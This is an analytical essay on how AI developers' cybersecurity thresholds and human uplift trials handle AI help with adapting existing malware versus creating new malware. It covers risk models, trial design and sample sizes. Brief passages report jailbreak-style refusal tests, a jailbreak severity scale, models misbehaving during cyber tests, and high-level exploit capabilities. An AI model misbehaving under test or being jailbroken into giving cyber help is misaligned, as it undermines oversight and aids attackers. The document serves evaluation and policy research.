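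A model meets Google DeepMind's threshold when it gives enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". This wording leaves unclear whether ten thousand adapted attacks would count, since they could add up to severe harm even if none had a high impact alone. The Frontier Model Forum considers it an open question for the whole industry how to define uplift that is spread across many novices, as opposed to uplift that lets one attacker do something enormous.

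Meta's third threshold covers widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud and scams. So a company can write a threshold for harm that builds up over many ordinary crimes, though Meta has not written one for malware.

Anthropic's thresholds used to be more like the other companies'. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum listed an Anthropic threshold for enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks, with "developing complex malware" among the examples. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February, and the July version has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for cyberattacks. Anthropic limits the policy to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems.

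Anthropic still assesses cyber risk. It covers cyber offence in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53, California's frontier AI law. The framework sorts models' capabilities into tiers. Anthropic has also asked governments to regulate four catastrophic risks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the cyber risk among them is large-scale vulnerability discovery, which again leaves out adapting existing malicious code.

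Companies distinguish between known and novel threats in biology. Anthropic has one threshold for helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and another for helping well-resourced teams develop new ones. OpenAI's High biological threshold covers help that lets novices create known threats, and its Critical threshold includes help that lets experts create novel ones. Neither company has a matching pair of thresholds for malware. One good reason may be that a known pathogen can kill a great many people, while most known malware can't cause comparable harm.

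### Which evidence decides whether a model meets a threshold?

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High in cybersecurity. In August 2026, it said it could not rule out that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level. On September 1, it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was its first Critical model.

Benchmark results and expert-led work on hardened software led to that decision. The benchmark results included the perfect score on ExploitBench and results on a newer set of 20 serious flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. While working on the newer set, Astra found two other flaws that nobody had disclosed and used them in an exploit. In the expert-led work, Astra built an attack that broke out of a browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

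This evidence closely matches the first of OpenAI's two conditions for Critical, that a model can find and exploit undisclosed flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention. It includes no comparison with people working without Astra, but a model could meet the Critical threshold without anyone having measured uplift, because the threshold is defined by what the model can do.

Adaptation may still have played a small part. The browser attack is probably the one that Astra first built against a weaker copy of the browser and then spent 12 hours adapting to the public release. If so, adaptation helped show that Astra could defeat a hardened target, but only because Astra had also found the flaws. Adapting somebody else's published exploit would not have met the condition.

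The choice of threshold also affects what the safeguards are meant to prevent. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards must prevent attackers from using it to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets. In tests with prompts designed to get round its training, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of those requests may have been for help adapting malware, but a single refusal rate can't show how often Astra refused them.

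Anthropic's September system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports cyber results, but the company's scaling policy has no threshold for them. The four tests named in the card's summary, ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym, all involve finding or exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic also raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because models had recently misbehaved during cyber tests.

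The Frontier Model Forum's list of six areas that companies commonly evaluate also has no separate area for adapting existing code. Malicious code generation, in which a model writes code for a specified harmful purpose, is creation. Using common security tools such as Metasploit is close to unchanged reuse. The other four areas are reconnaissance, social engineering, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and network operations. A model might still adapt code during some of these tasks.

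### How much uplift is "material"?

Amazon's threshold requires "material" uplift, Microsoft's "meaningful" uplift and Google DeepMind's "sufficient" uplift, but none of them gives an amount. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers therefore have to use their own judgement, and that this makes companies' decisions harder to compare.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

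Those scores measure companies' written commitments, so a company could behave better or worse than its score. They also describe the 2025 frameworks, before Anthropic rewrote its policy. But the missing amounts still matter when applying a threshold to adaptation. In RAND's chatbot trial, AI raised novices' completion rate on the easiest attack by 18 percentage points. Two companies could both trust that estimate and still reasonably disagree about whether the increase was material.

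Vague wording also makes a framework harder to enforce. Stelling and colleagues point out that California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, but that what counts as a violation is still unclear. It would be difficult to prove that a company had ignored "material" uplift if the company had never said how much uplift counted as material.

How much a model helps an attacker also depends on what existing tools can do, which changes over time. Anthropic has drafted a scale for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. IT Brief New Zealand reports that the draft uses Log4Shell, a famous flaw in widely used software, as an example. Finding Log4Shell before its disclosure would have been a major gain for an attacker, but scanners and existing models can already find it, so doing so now would be no gain.

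That is the right way to judge a single jailbreak, but it could hide a large total effect when applied to one model after another. Suppose each of five successive models cuts the time needed to adapt a piece of malware by 20% compared with the model before. A company might judge each cut immaterial, yet after the fifth model the work would take about a third of the original time. Slow improvements in familiar work are easier to miss this way than the first discovery of a serious new flaw.

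Under Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak can also count as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task needs. This criterion could cover jailbreaks that help attackers adapt existing code, but here too "materially" has no numerical threshold.

### Which costly stages does AI make cheaper?

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed starting instead with the stages of an attack. They asked which stages take the most resources, and looked for those where AI could greatly reduce the resources needed. They based their categories of attack on real attempts to use AI that Google's Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant had recorded.

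How much time a model saves an attacker depends partly on how long each stage of the attack takes. Suppose an attack takes 100 hours: 10 to research the target, 60 to get an existing exploit to work against it, and 30 to move through the network. A model that halves the research time saves 5 hours, while one that halves the time spent on the exploit saves 30, even if its answers are no more impressive.

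Unlike most of the thresholds, this approach can distinguish hard adaptation from easy adaptation. It would give a lot of weight to help with moving ransomware to VMware ESXi and very little to help with the leaked LockBit builder, whether or not the resulting code was new.

Cost per attack can understate the benefit of automating a cheap stage, because that stage may still limit how many attacks one person can run. If preparing each copy takes ten minutes of someone's attention, automating it might save little on one attack but allow thousands more. The seven categories also don't separate adapted malware from new malware, because "malware" is a single category alongside others such as phishing and zero-day attacks.

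The Frontier Model Forum now recommends a similar method, which it calls a bottleneck assessment. Developers check whether a model does certain difficult tasks significantly better than other available resources. The Forum's list of these tasks includes finding a zero-day exploit, developing complex malware and attacking a hardened target. Developing complex malware could include adapting existing malware, but a company that followed the list might never test a model on code someone else wrote.

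### Estimating the risk of a whole attack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate the harm AI adds in dollars. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Murray also co-wrote the review of safety frameworks, and both projects come mainly from SaferAI, a group that wants AI companies to measure risk as other dangerous industries do.

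Each model multiplies four factors to get the expected loss per year:

Expected loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does. The probability of success is therefore the probability of the first step, times the probability of the second given that the first worked, and so on. Murray and colleagues then define two kinds of uplift as ratios:

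Efficacy uplift = probability of success with AI ÷ probability of success at baseline

Volume uplift = (attackers × attempts with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts at baseline)

In an invented example, an attack has three steps whose chances of success are 80%, 50% and 25%, so the whole attack works 10% of the time. If AI raises the last step's chance to 50%, the attack works 20% of the time, and the efficacy uplift is 2. If AI also increases the number of attackers from 100 to 150 and the attempts each makes in a year from 4 to 6, total attempts rise from 400 to 900, and the volume uplift is 2.25. Successful attacks go from 40 a year to 180, which is 4.5 times as many.

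AI help with adapting code could raise either ratio. It would raise the efficacy uplift if it made attackers' existing exploits work more often, and the volume uplift if it let people who had never had usable code attempt an attack.

#### How benchmarks and experts supply the numbers

The baseline comes from data on past attacks, mostly from the two or three years before attackers used AI widely. This baseline suits adaptation well because attackers in those years already had leaked source code, public exploits and builders.

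The estimates with AI depend on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws. For each factor, an expert reads a description of a benchmark task and estimates what the factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to that difficulty. The benchmark score determines how capable an AI the expert assumes, and the uplift comes from the expert's estimates.

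For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, nine security experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their reasons, and then estimated again. With ten factors and five tasks per benchmark, each expert had to make about 50 estimates. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts, and a human expert checked for implausible answers. The researchers then drew many random values from all the ranges to get a spread of possible losses.

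#### What the models found

The AI of late 2025 increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest proportional increase for phishing by amateurs. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks increased the risk further. AI did not consistently help beginners more than experts, or the reverse, and no single factor explained most of the increase across all nine scenarios.

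Estimated risk fell in the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. This is only weak evidence that AI made those attackers less dangerous. The simulated experts' answers suggested that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's. Narrowing a range can lower the average loss by removing a small chance of a very large one, even if the most likely outcome stays the same.

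Using human experts instead of experts simulated by Claude made a large difference to the estimates. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. For ransomware attacks on small businesses, the only scenario with both sets of estimates, the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large with the humans' estimates as with Claude's. The humans also disagreed more with each other as the imagined AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and describe them as a starting point for argument.

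The 2025 estimates are also out of date. They assumed an AI that solved 55% of Cybench, and models now solve all of it, so by that benchmark AI has already reached the more dangerous of the two cases.

#### Where adaptation disappears in the models

The steps in each attack come from MITRE's ATT&CK, which lists both developing and obtaining malicious code under Resource Development. Murray and colleagues sometimes set the probability of success at that step to 100%, reasoning that an attack can't begin until the attacker has the code. They account for failure to prepare by lowering the number of attempts, and for poor preparation by lowering the chance of success at later steps.

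This is a sensible way to avoid counting the same failure twice, but it mixes help with adapting malware in with everything else that affects how often people attack and how well they do. Some scenarios treat evading defences similarly, although most of the experiments on modifying malware were about evasion. Readers can't work out from the published results how much of the added risk came from adapting malware and how much from writing it new.

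### Rare disasters or common attacks?

One argument for concentrating on new and severe attacks is that the worst of them, such as an exploit for an undisclosed flaw in widely used software, could do enormous damage before anyone had a patch. Defenders can do more about adapted attacks, because they can install the patch for a known vulnerability and their security products may recognise parts of the old code.

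OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work, including defensive work. Security staff routinely adapt public exploits to check whether their own systems are vulnerable. If any useful help with adaptation could trigger a threshold, nearly every capable model might face the same restrictions, and attackers could often switch to a downloadable model. Restricting an ability that only two or three models have is likely to prevent more harm.

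But far more people can adapt existing malicious code than write it new, and a threshold based on hardened targets could miss a large increase in successful attacks on other targets.

Expected loss can be used to compare the two, again with invented figures. If help with adaptation leads to 2,000 more successful ransomware attacks a year, costing $250,000 each, it adds $500 million to expected annual losses. Help with creation adds the same amount if it raises the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by one percentage point. Someone who cares only about average losses should worry equally about both, while someone who thinks society can absorb many small losses but not one huge one should worry more about the second.

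The two figures would not be equally easy to check. Investigators could notice 2,000 extra attacks within a year, even if they struggled to show that AI had caused them. Nobody could confirm a one-point rise in the risk of a disaster by watching what happened, since it would mean one more disaster a century. That difficulty is a reason to rely on capability tests for rare attacks, but a poor reason to leave common attacks out of thresholds and risk models.

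Severe attacks can reuse existing exploits. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that companies study past catastrophes such as NotPetya, destructive malware that spread around the world in 2017. NotPetya spread partly by using EternalBlue, an exploit leaked from the US National Security Agency, and Microsoft had already patched the flaw that EternalBlue targeted. A threshold limited to undisclosed flaws would exclude help with such an attack.

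Companies could set separate thresholds for the two kinds of harm. Several frameworks already have tiers with stronger measures for greater risks, and crossing a threshold for cumulative harm from adapted malware could lead to closer account monitoring without restricting access for everyone. Each company would still have to decide how many additional attacks were too many, and none of the six has published such a number.

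## How could uplift on adaptation and creation be compared fairly and safely?

The fairest comparison would be a trial with four groups of people. Two groups would adapt a program that the researchers supply, one with AI and one without. The other two would write a program from scratch, one with AI and one without. The programs could be harmless. None of the hacking trials described above has this design, which would need many more people than they had.

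### The four groups

Researchers would assign participants to the groups at random. The uplift on each task, adaptation or creation, is the difference in results between that task's two groups. Subtracting one uplift from the other shows which kind of work AI helps with more. Researchers should also run the model by itself on both tasks, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. This requires no extra participants.

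A trial needs fewer people if each of them does one task with AI and another without it, because everyone serves as their own comparison. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) uses this approach, called a crossover design, to study how AI affects freelance developers patching vulnerable code. Its target is 60 participants, enough to detect a medium-sized effect. But people may remember what the AI taught them in the first task, and nobody can write a program from scratch once they have seen a finished version. Each person would therefore need a different program for each task, and those programs might not be equally hard.

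### Making a plan or improving one

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*. They call help with making a plan from scratch "generative uplift" and help with improving an existing plan "revisionist uplift". Their experimental design could work for software too.

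Gupta and colleagues studied three groups. The first planned without the model on one day and revised the plan with it on another. The second planned without the model, and the third had it from the start. To measure generative uplift, they compared the third group's plans with all the plans made without the model. To measure revisionist uplift, they compared the first group's plans before and after revision. Experts scored the plans without knowing which ones were made or revised with the model.

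In at least one subject area, the two kinds of uplift were both statistically significant but went in opposite directions. Measuring only one would have been misleading, which is a good reason to test adaptation and creation separately.

Revisionist uplift is an imperfect measure of uplift on adaptation, though. Participants revised their own plans, while attackers often adapt code that someone else wrote. Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from spending a second day on it. The four-group trial avoids both problems if everyone in the adaptation groups starts with the same unfamiliar program and has the same amount of time.

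Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if it is statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range. A minimum size is useful because even a trivial effect can be statistically significant in a very large trial. But they also require both kinds of uplift to meet this standard, which would be a mistake for malware. A model that raised success by 30 percentage points on adaptation and 2 points on creation would not meet it, even though the model could help many attackers.

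### Equal difficulty or typical difficulty?

Researchers could match the tasks for difficulty by testing several on people without AI, then choosing an adaptation task and a creation task that similar shares of them completed. If AI uplift still differed between the two tasks, the kind of work would be a more likely reason.

But equally hard tasks may not resemble what attackers do. If most real adaptations are easier than most new programs, a trial with equally hard tasks would be a poor guide to how many attacks AI adds. To estimate that number, researchers need tasks of typical difficulty for each kind of work, even if one kind is much harder. They could include both easy and hard tasks of each kind, but they would then have less data on each.

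Alternatively, every group could aim for the same finished program. The adaptation groups might receive a program that sorts photographs by name and make it sort them by date as well, while the creation groups write a program that does both. Everyone's work could then go through the same tests. But the adaptation groups would have a head start, so the baselines would probably differ.

The result could also depend on a quirk of one program, so a software trial could use several programs of each kind. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) similarly used eight sets of tasks to compare biology novices with and without language models.

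The tasks must also be hard enough for the model. If an agent could do both by itself, as Sperisen and colleagues found with RAND's challenges, nearly everyone with AI would succeed at both. If 60% of people could do the adaptation task without AI and 5% could do the creation task, the uplifts would be about 40 and 95 percentage points. The gap between them would come entirely from what people could do without AI.

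### Skill, tools and time

How much AI helps depends on who takes part. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum level of education for their non-experts, and a software trial could do the same with programming experience. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends first measuring participants' expertise and familiarity with AI, then randomising separately within each level. Otherwise one group could get more of the good programmers by chance.

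Familiarity with AI can matter as much as programming skill. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies. One expected a complete newcomer to AI to gain little from it, but thought the same person might do much better after six months of learning to use it. A short training session before the trial would reduce this problem, though attackers may have had far more practice.

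The groups without AI need search engines and their usual tools, or the baseline will be too low. But someone who is supposed to write a new program may find one online and modify it, and a model that is supposed to modify a supplied program may write a new one instead. Researchers should record when this happens but still analyse participants in their assigned groups. If weaker programmers were more likely to modify existing code, moving them to an adaptation group afterwards would make the creation groups look more skilled than they were.

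It is also difficult to stop the control group from using AI. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, point out that performance bonuses give participants a reason to cheat. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested restricted laptops and a period after the trial when participants could admit without penalty that they had used AI. Researchers also need to keep the model the same throughout the trial. One interviewee working on a cybersecurity study found that a model refused more requests after an update.

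A single time limit can favour one kind of work. After an hour, perhaps nobody has finished a new program, with or without AI, while after two weeks almost everyone may have finished the adaptation. Researchers can instead record when each person finishes and compare the share who have finished after each hour. This also keeps people who never finish in the results.

The comparison also needs a definition of success that works for both tasks. An adapted program has to do something new without losing its original function, while a new program has to do everything its specification requires. Suppose 75 of 100 people add the new feature to an existing program, but 20 of those 75 break its original function. Only 55 have succeeded, and a test that checked only the new feature would overstate the success rate by 20 percentage points.

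### Which uplift adds more successful attacks?

Even a perfect trial would not show whether AI leads to more attacks by helping attackers adapt existing malicious code or by helping them write new code, because that also depends on how often they attempt each.

| | Adaptation | Creation |
|---|---|---|
| Success without AI | 60% | 5% |
| Success with AI | 75% | 25% |
| Difference | 15 percentage points | 20 percentage points |
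| Ratio | 1.25 | 5 |
| Attempts, out of 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Successful attempts without AI | 54 | 0.5 |
| Successful attempts with AI | 67.5 | 2.5 |
| Successes that AI adds | 13.5 | 2 |

AI raises the success rate more for creation than for adaptation, whether the increase is measured as a difference or a ratio. But it adds almost seven times as many successes through adaptation as through creation, because nine in ten attempts are adaptations. With these success rates, AI adds more successes through adaptation whenever adaptations make up more than about 57% of attempts.

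Counting the harm from each success can reverse the conclusion again. If each success with adapted malware costs victims $100,000 and each one with new malware costs them $1 million, AI adds $1.35 million of harm through adaptation and $2 million through creation. Creation adds more harm whenever a success with new malware does more than 6.75 times as much damage as one with adapted malware.

The trial would supply the success rates, but the frequencies and costs would have to come from real attacks, and nobody has good figures for how those divide between adapted and new code. The example also assumes that attackers make the same number of attempts with AI as without it. If AI saved them enough time to make 200 attempts, in the same proportions, total successes would rise from 54.5 to 140 rather than 70. Attackers might also change the proportions, because they can give up adapting old code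 if a model makes it easier to write something new. A trial would miss this shift if researchers assigned participants to one task or the other.

### How many people would the trial need?

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80% power and call a result statistically significant at the 5% level. For two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

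*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For a rise from 60% to 75% on adaptation, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4275 ÷ 0.0225, or about 150 people per group and 300 across the two adaptation groups. The rise from 5% to 25% on creation is easier to detect and needs only about 50 per group, though the formula is less accurate when success is rare.

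The next table gives the chance of detecting the rise from 60% to 75% with groups as large as those in three recent studies.

| People per group | Study with groups of about this size | Chance of detecting the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yu and colleagues | About one in six |
| 44 | Gupta and colleagues | About one in three |
| 78 | Aguirre and colleagues | About one in two |
| 150 | None of the three | Four in five |

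Yu and colleagues had only 20 people in each group, but that was enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 15% and 65%. Aguirre and colleagues, who ran the RAND trial, divided 157 people between AI and no AI, and their results for each skill level come from even smaller groups. Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants but divided them among four subject areas with three groups each. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median sample of 110 people, and only three had more than 1,000.

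Finding out whether AI helps more with one kind of work than the other takes far more people than detecting either uplift alone. In the example, detecting the 5-percentage-point difference between the uplifts with 80% power would take about 2,080 people per group, or more than 8,300 in all. Gupta and colleagues invited over 7,000 people to get 527 participants. At that rate, this trial would need about 110,000 invitations.

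The statistician Andrew Gelman explains why in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). An interaction is a difference between two effects, such as the gap between the uplifts on adaptation and creation. With groups of equal size, its standard error, a measure of uncertainty, is twice that of the average effect. If the gap is also half as large as the average effect, it is a quarter as large relative to its standard error, so detecting it takes 4², or 16, times as many people. In the example, the average uplift is 17.5 points and the gap is 5 points, so detecting the gap takes 49 times as many people as detecting the average.

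A small trial that finds a significant gap will probably exaggerate it. Gelman calculates that a trial with 80% power to detect an average effect has only 10% power to detect a gap half that size. When such a trial finds a significant gap, its estimate is on average more than three times the true size.

Measured as ratios, the example's uplifts of 1.25 for adaptation and 5 for creation are much further apart relative to their uncertainty, so about 95 people per group might be enough to distinguish them. But only about five people in the group creating without AI would succeed, so two more successes by chance would cut the creation ratio from 5 to about 3.5.

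A trial with 600 people, 150 in each of the four groups, would still be useful. If it found the success rates in the example, the 95% confidence interval for the uplift on adaptation would run from about 5 to 25 percentage points. The interval for the gap between the two uplifts would run from 8 points in favour of adaptation to 18 in favour of creation. Researchers could report all four success rates and say that they did not know which uplift was larger.

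### How strict should the statistics be?

Vaccaro and colleagues want 95% power instead of 80%, because they think missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* gives more weight to false alarms and recommends a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, since early mistakes could set a bad precedent for the field. Either change would raise the sample size needed to detect the adaptation uplift to roughly 250 per group, and both together would raise it to about 380.

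Vaccaro and colleagues' priorities make more sense for a company deciding whether a model needs safeguards, because the company can relax the safeguards if the alarm proves false. A stricter level is better for a general claim that AI helps attackers more with one kind of work than the other, because people might repeat that claim for years.

When a trial finds no significant uplift, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend checking whether the results rule out an uplift large enough to matter. If a company decided in advance that an uplift of 10 percentage points would matter, a confidence interval from −8 to 14 would not rule out an uplift of that size.

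Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, worry less about statistical power and favour describing closely what people do. To catch a kind of success that happens about 1% of the time, they suggest at least 100 people with AI as a starting point. A group that size would have only a 63% chance of including even one such success, and raising the chance to 95% would take about 300 people. Still, watching people work could show whether AI helped them understand the old program or write the new part, which success rates alone can't show.

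Large trials are also slow, and models may change before the results are ready. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. Little data exists for such estimates so far. Their review lists only nine public evaluations, and four of them give no figure for uplift. Separate estimates for adaptation and creation would need trials that measured both.

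### What do safe tests leave out?

The simplest precaution is to use harmless programs. Participants can run them, and researchers can check that they work. Nobody could carry out the weapons plans that Gupta and colleagues studied, so experts had to judge how likely the plans were to succeed. Researchers can also publish harmless programs in full, so that others can repeat the trial.

Harmless programs don't face security products or defenders, so the trial would leave out much of what makes malware hard to adapt. Models are also unlikely to refuse harmless requests, so the trial would miss any effect of refusals, which were rarer in RMCBench when requests started from existing malicious code.

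Vaccaro and colleagues propose checking whether performance on a stand-in task predicts performance on similar tasks. They suggest that stand-in performance should account for at least a quarter of the variation in those results before anyone uses it to predict performance on less similar tasks. This check could show that one harmless programming task is a good guide to another. Extending the findings from harmless programs to malware would still require judgement, because testing that directly would mean having people make malware.

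Isolated systems, such as the practice networks that UK AISI builds, keep mistakes from affecting anyone outside the trial. Telling participants to stay within limits is not enough. In the trial by Yu and colleagues, participants with AI made 505 attempts to act outside the permitted targets, compared with 8 by participants without it. Four participants made 87% of these 505 attempts.

Isolation makes a trial less realistic, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said of a cybersecurity study, "if it's not realistic, then who cares about the uplift that's given?" Cutting off internet access would probably distort adaptation more than creation. Even if researchers supplied a local library of harmless code, participants would miss much of the work of finding usable code and rejecting what is broken or fake.

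Researchers can also limit which tasks they use and who can see them. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggested that organisations build a shared library of standard tasks, which would spread the cost. Keeping sensitive tasks private also makes it less likely that future models will learn the answers in training. But a narrow set of tasks can miss uplift on other tasks, and outsiders who can't see the tasks can't judge whether the adaptation tasks were as hard as the creation tasks.

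The last precaution is to publish totals for each group and withhold participants' code and their conversations with the model. Readers then can't see how the AI helped or check the scoring. Some reports also leave out details that wouldn't help an attacker. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that company reports often didn't make clear whether participants had a day or a week. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to explain what "novice" meant and what effects the trial was large enough to detect, which wouldn't help an attacker either.

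Paskov and colleagues describe tiered access, in which the public gets enough information to interpret the result and approved reviewers can also see sensitive details. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to keep researchers' plans in a secure registry and have independent experts review the methods before a trial begins. For this comparison, the plan should specify whether the main result will be a difference, a ratio or an estimate of added attacks, so that researchers can't see the results first and then choose the measure that gives the answer they prefer.
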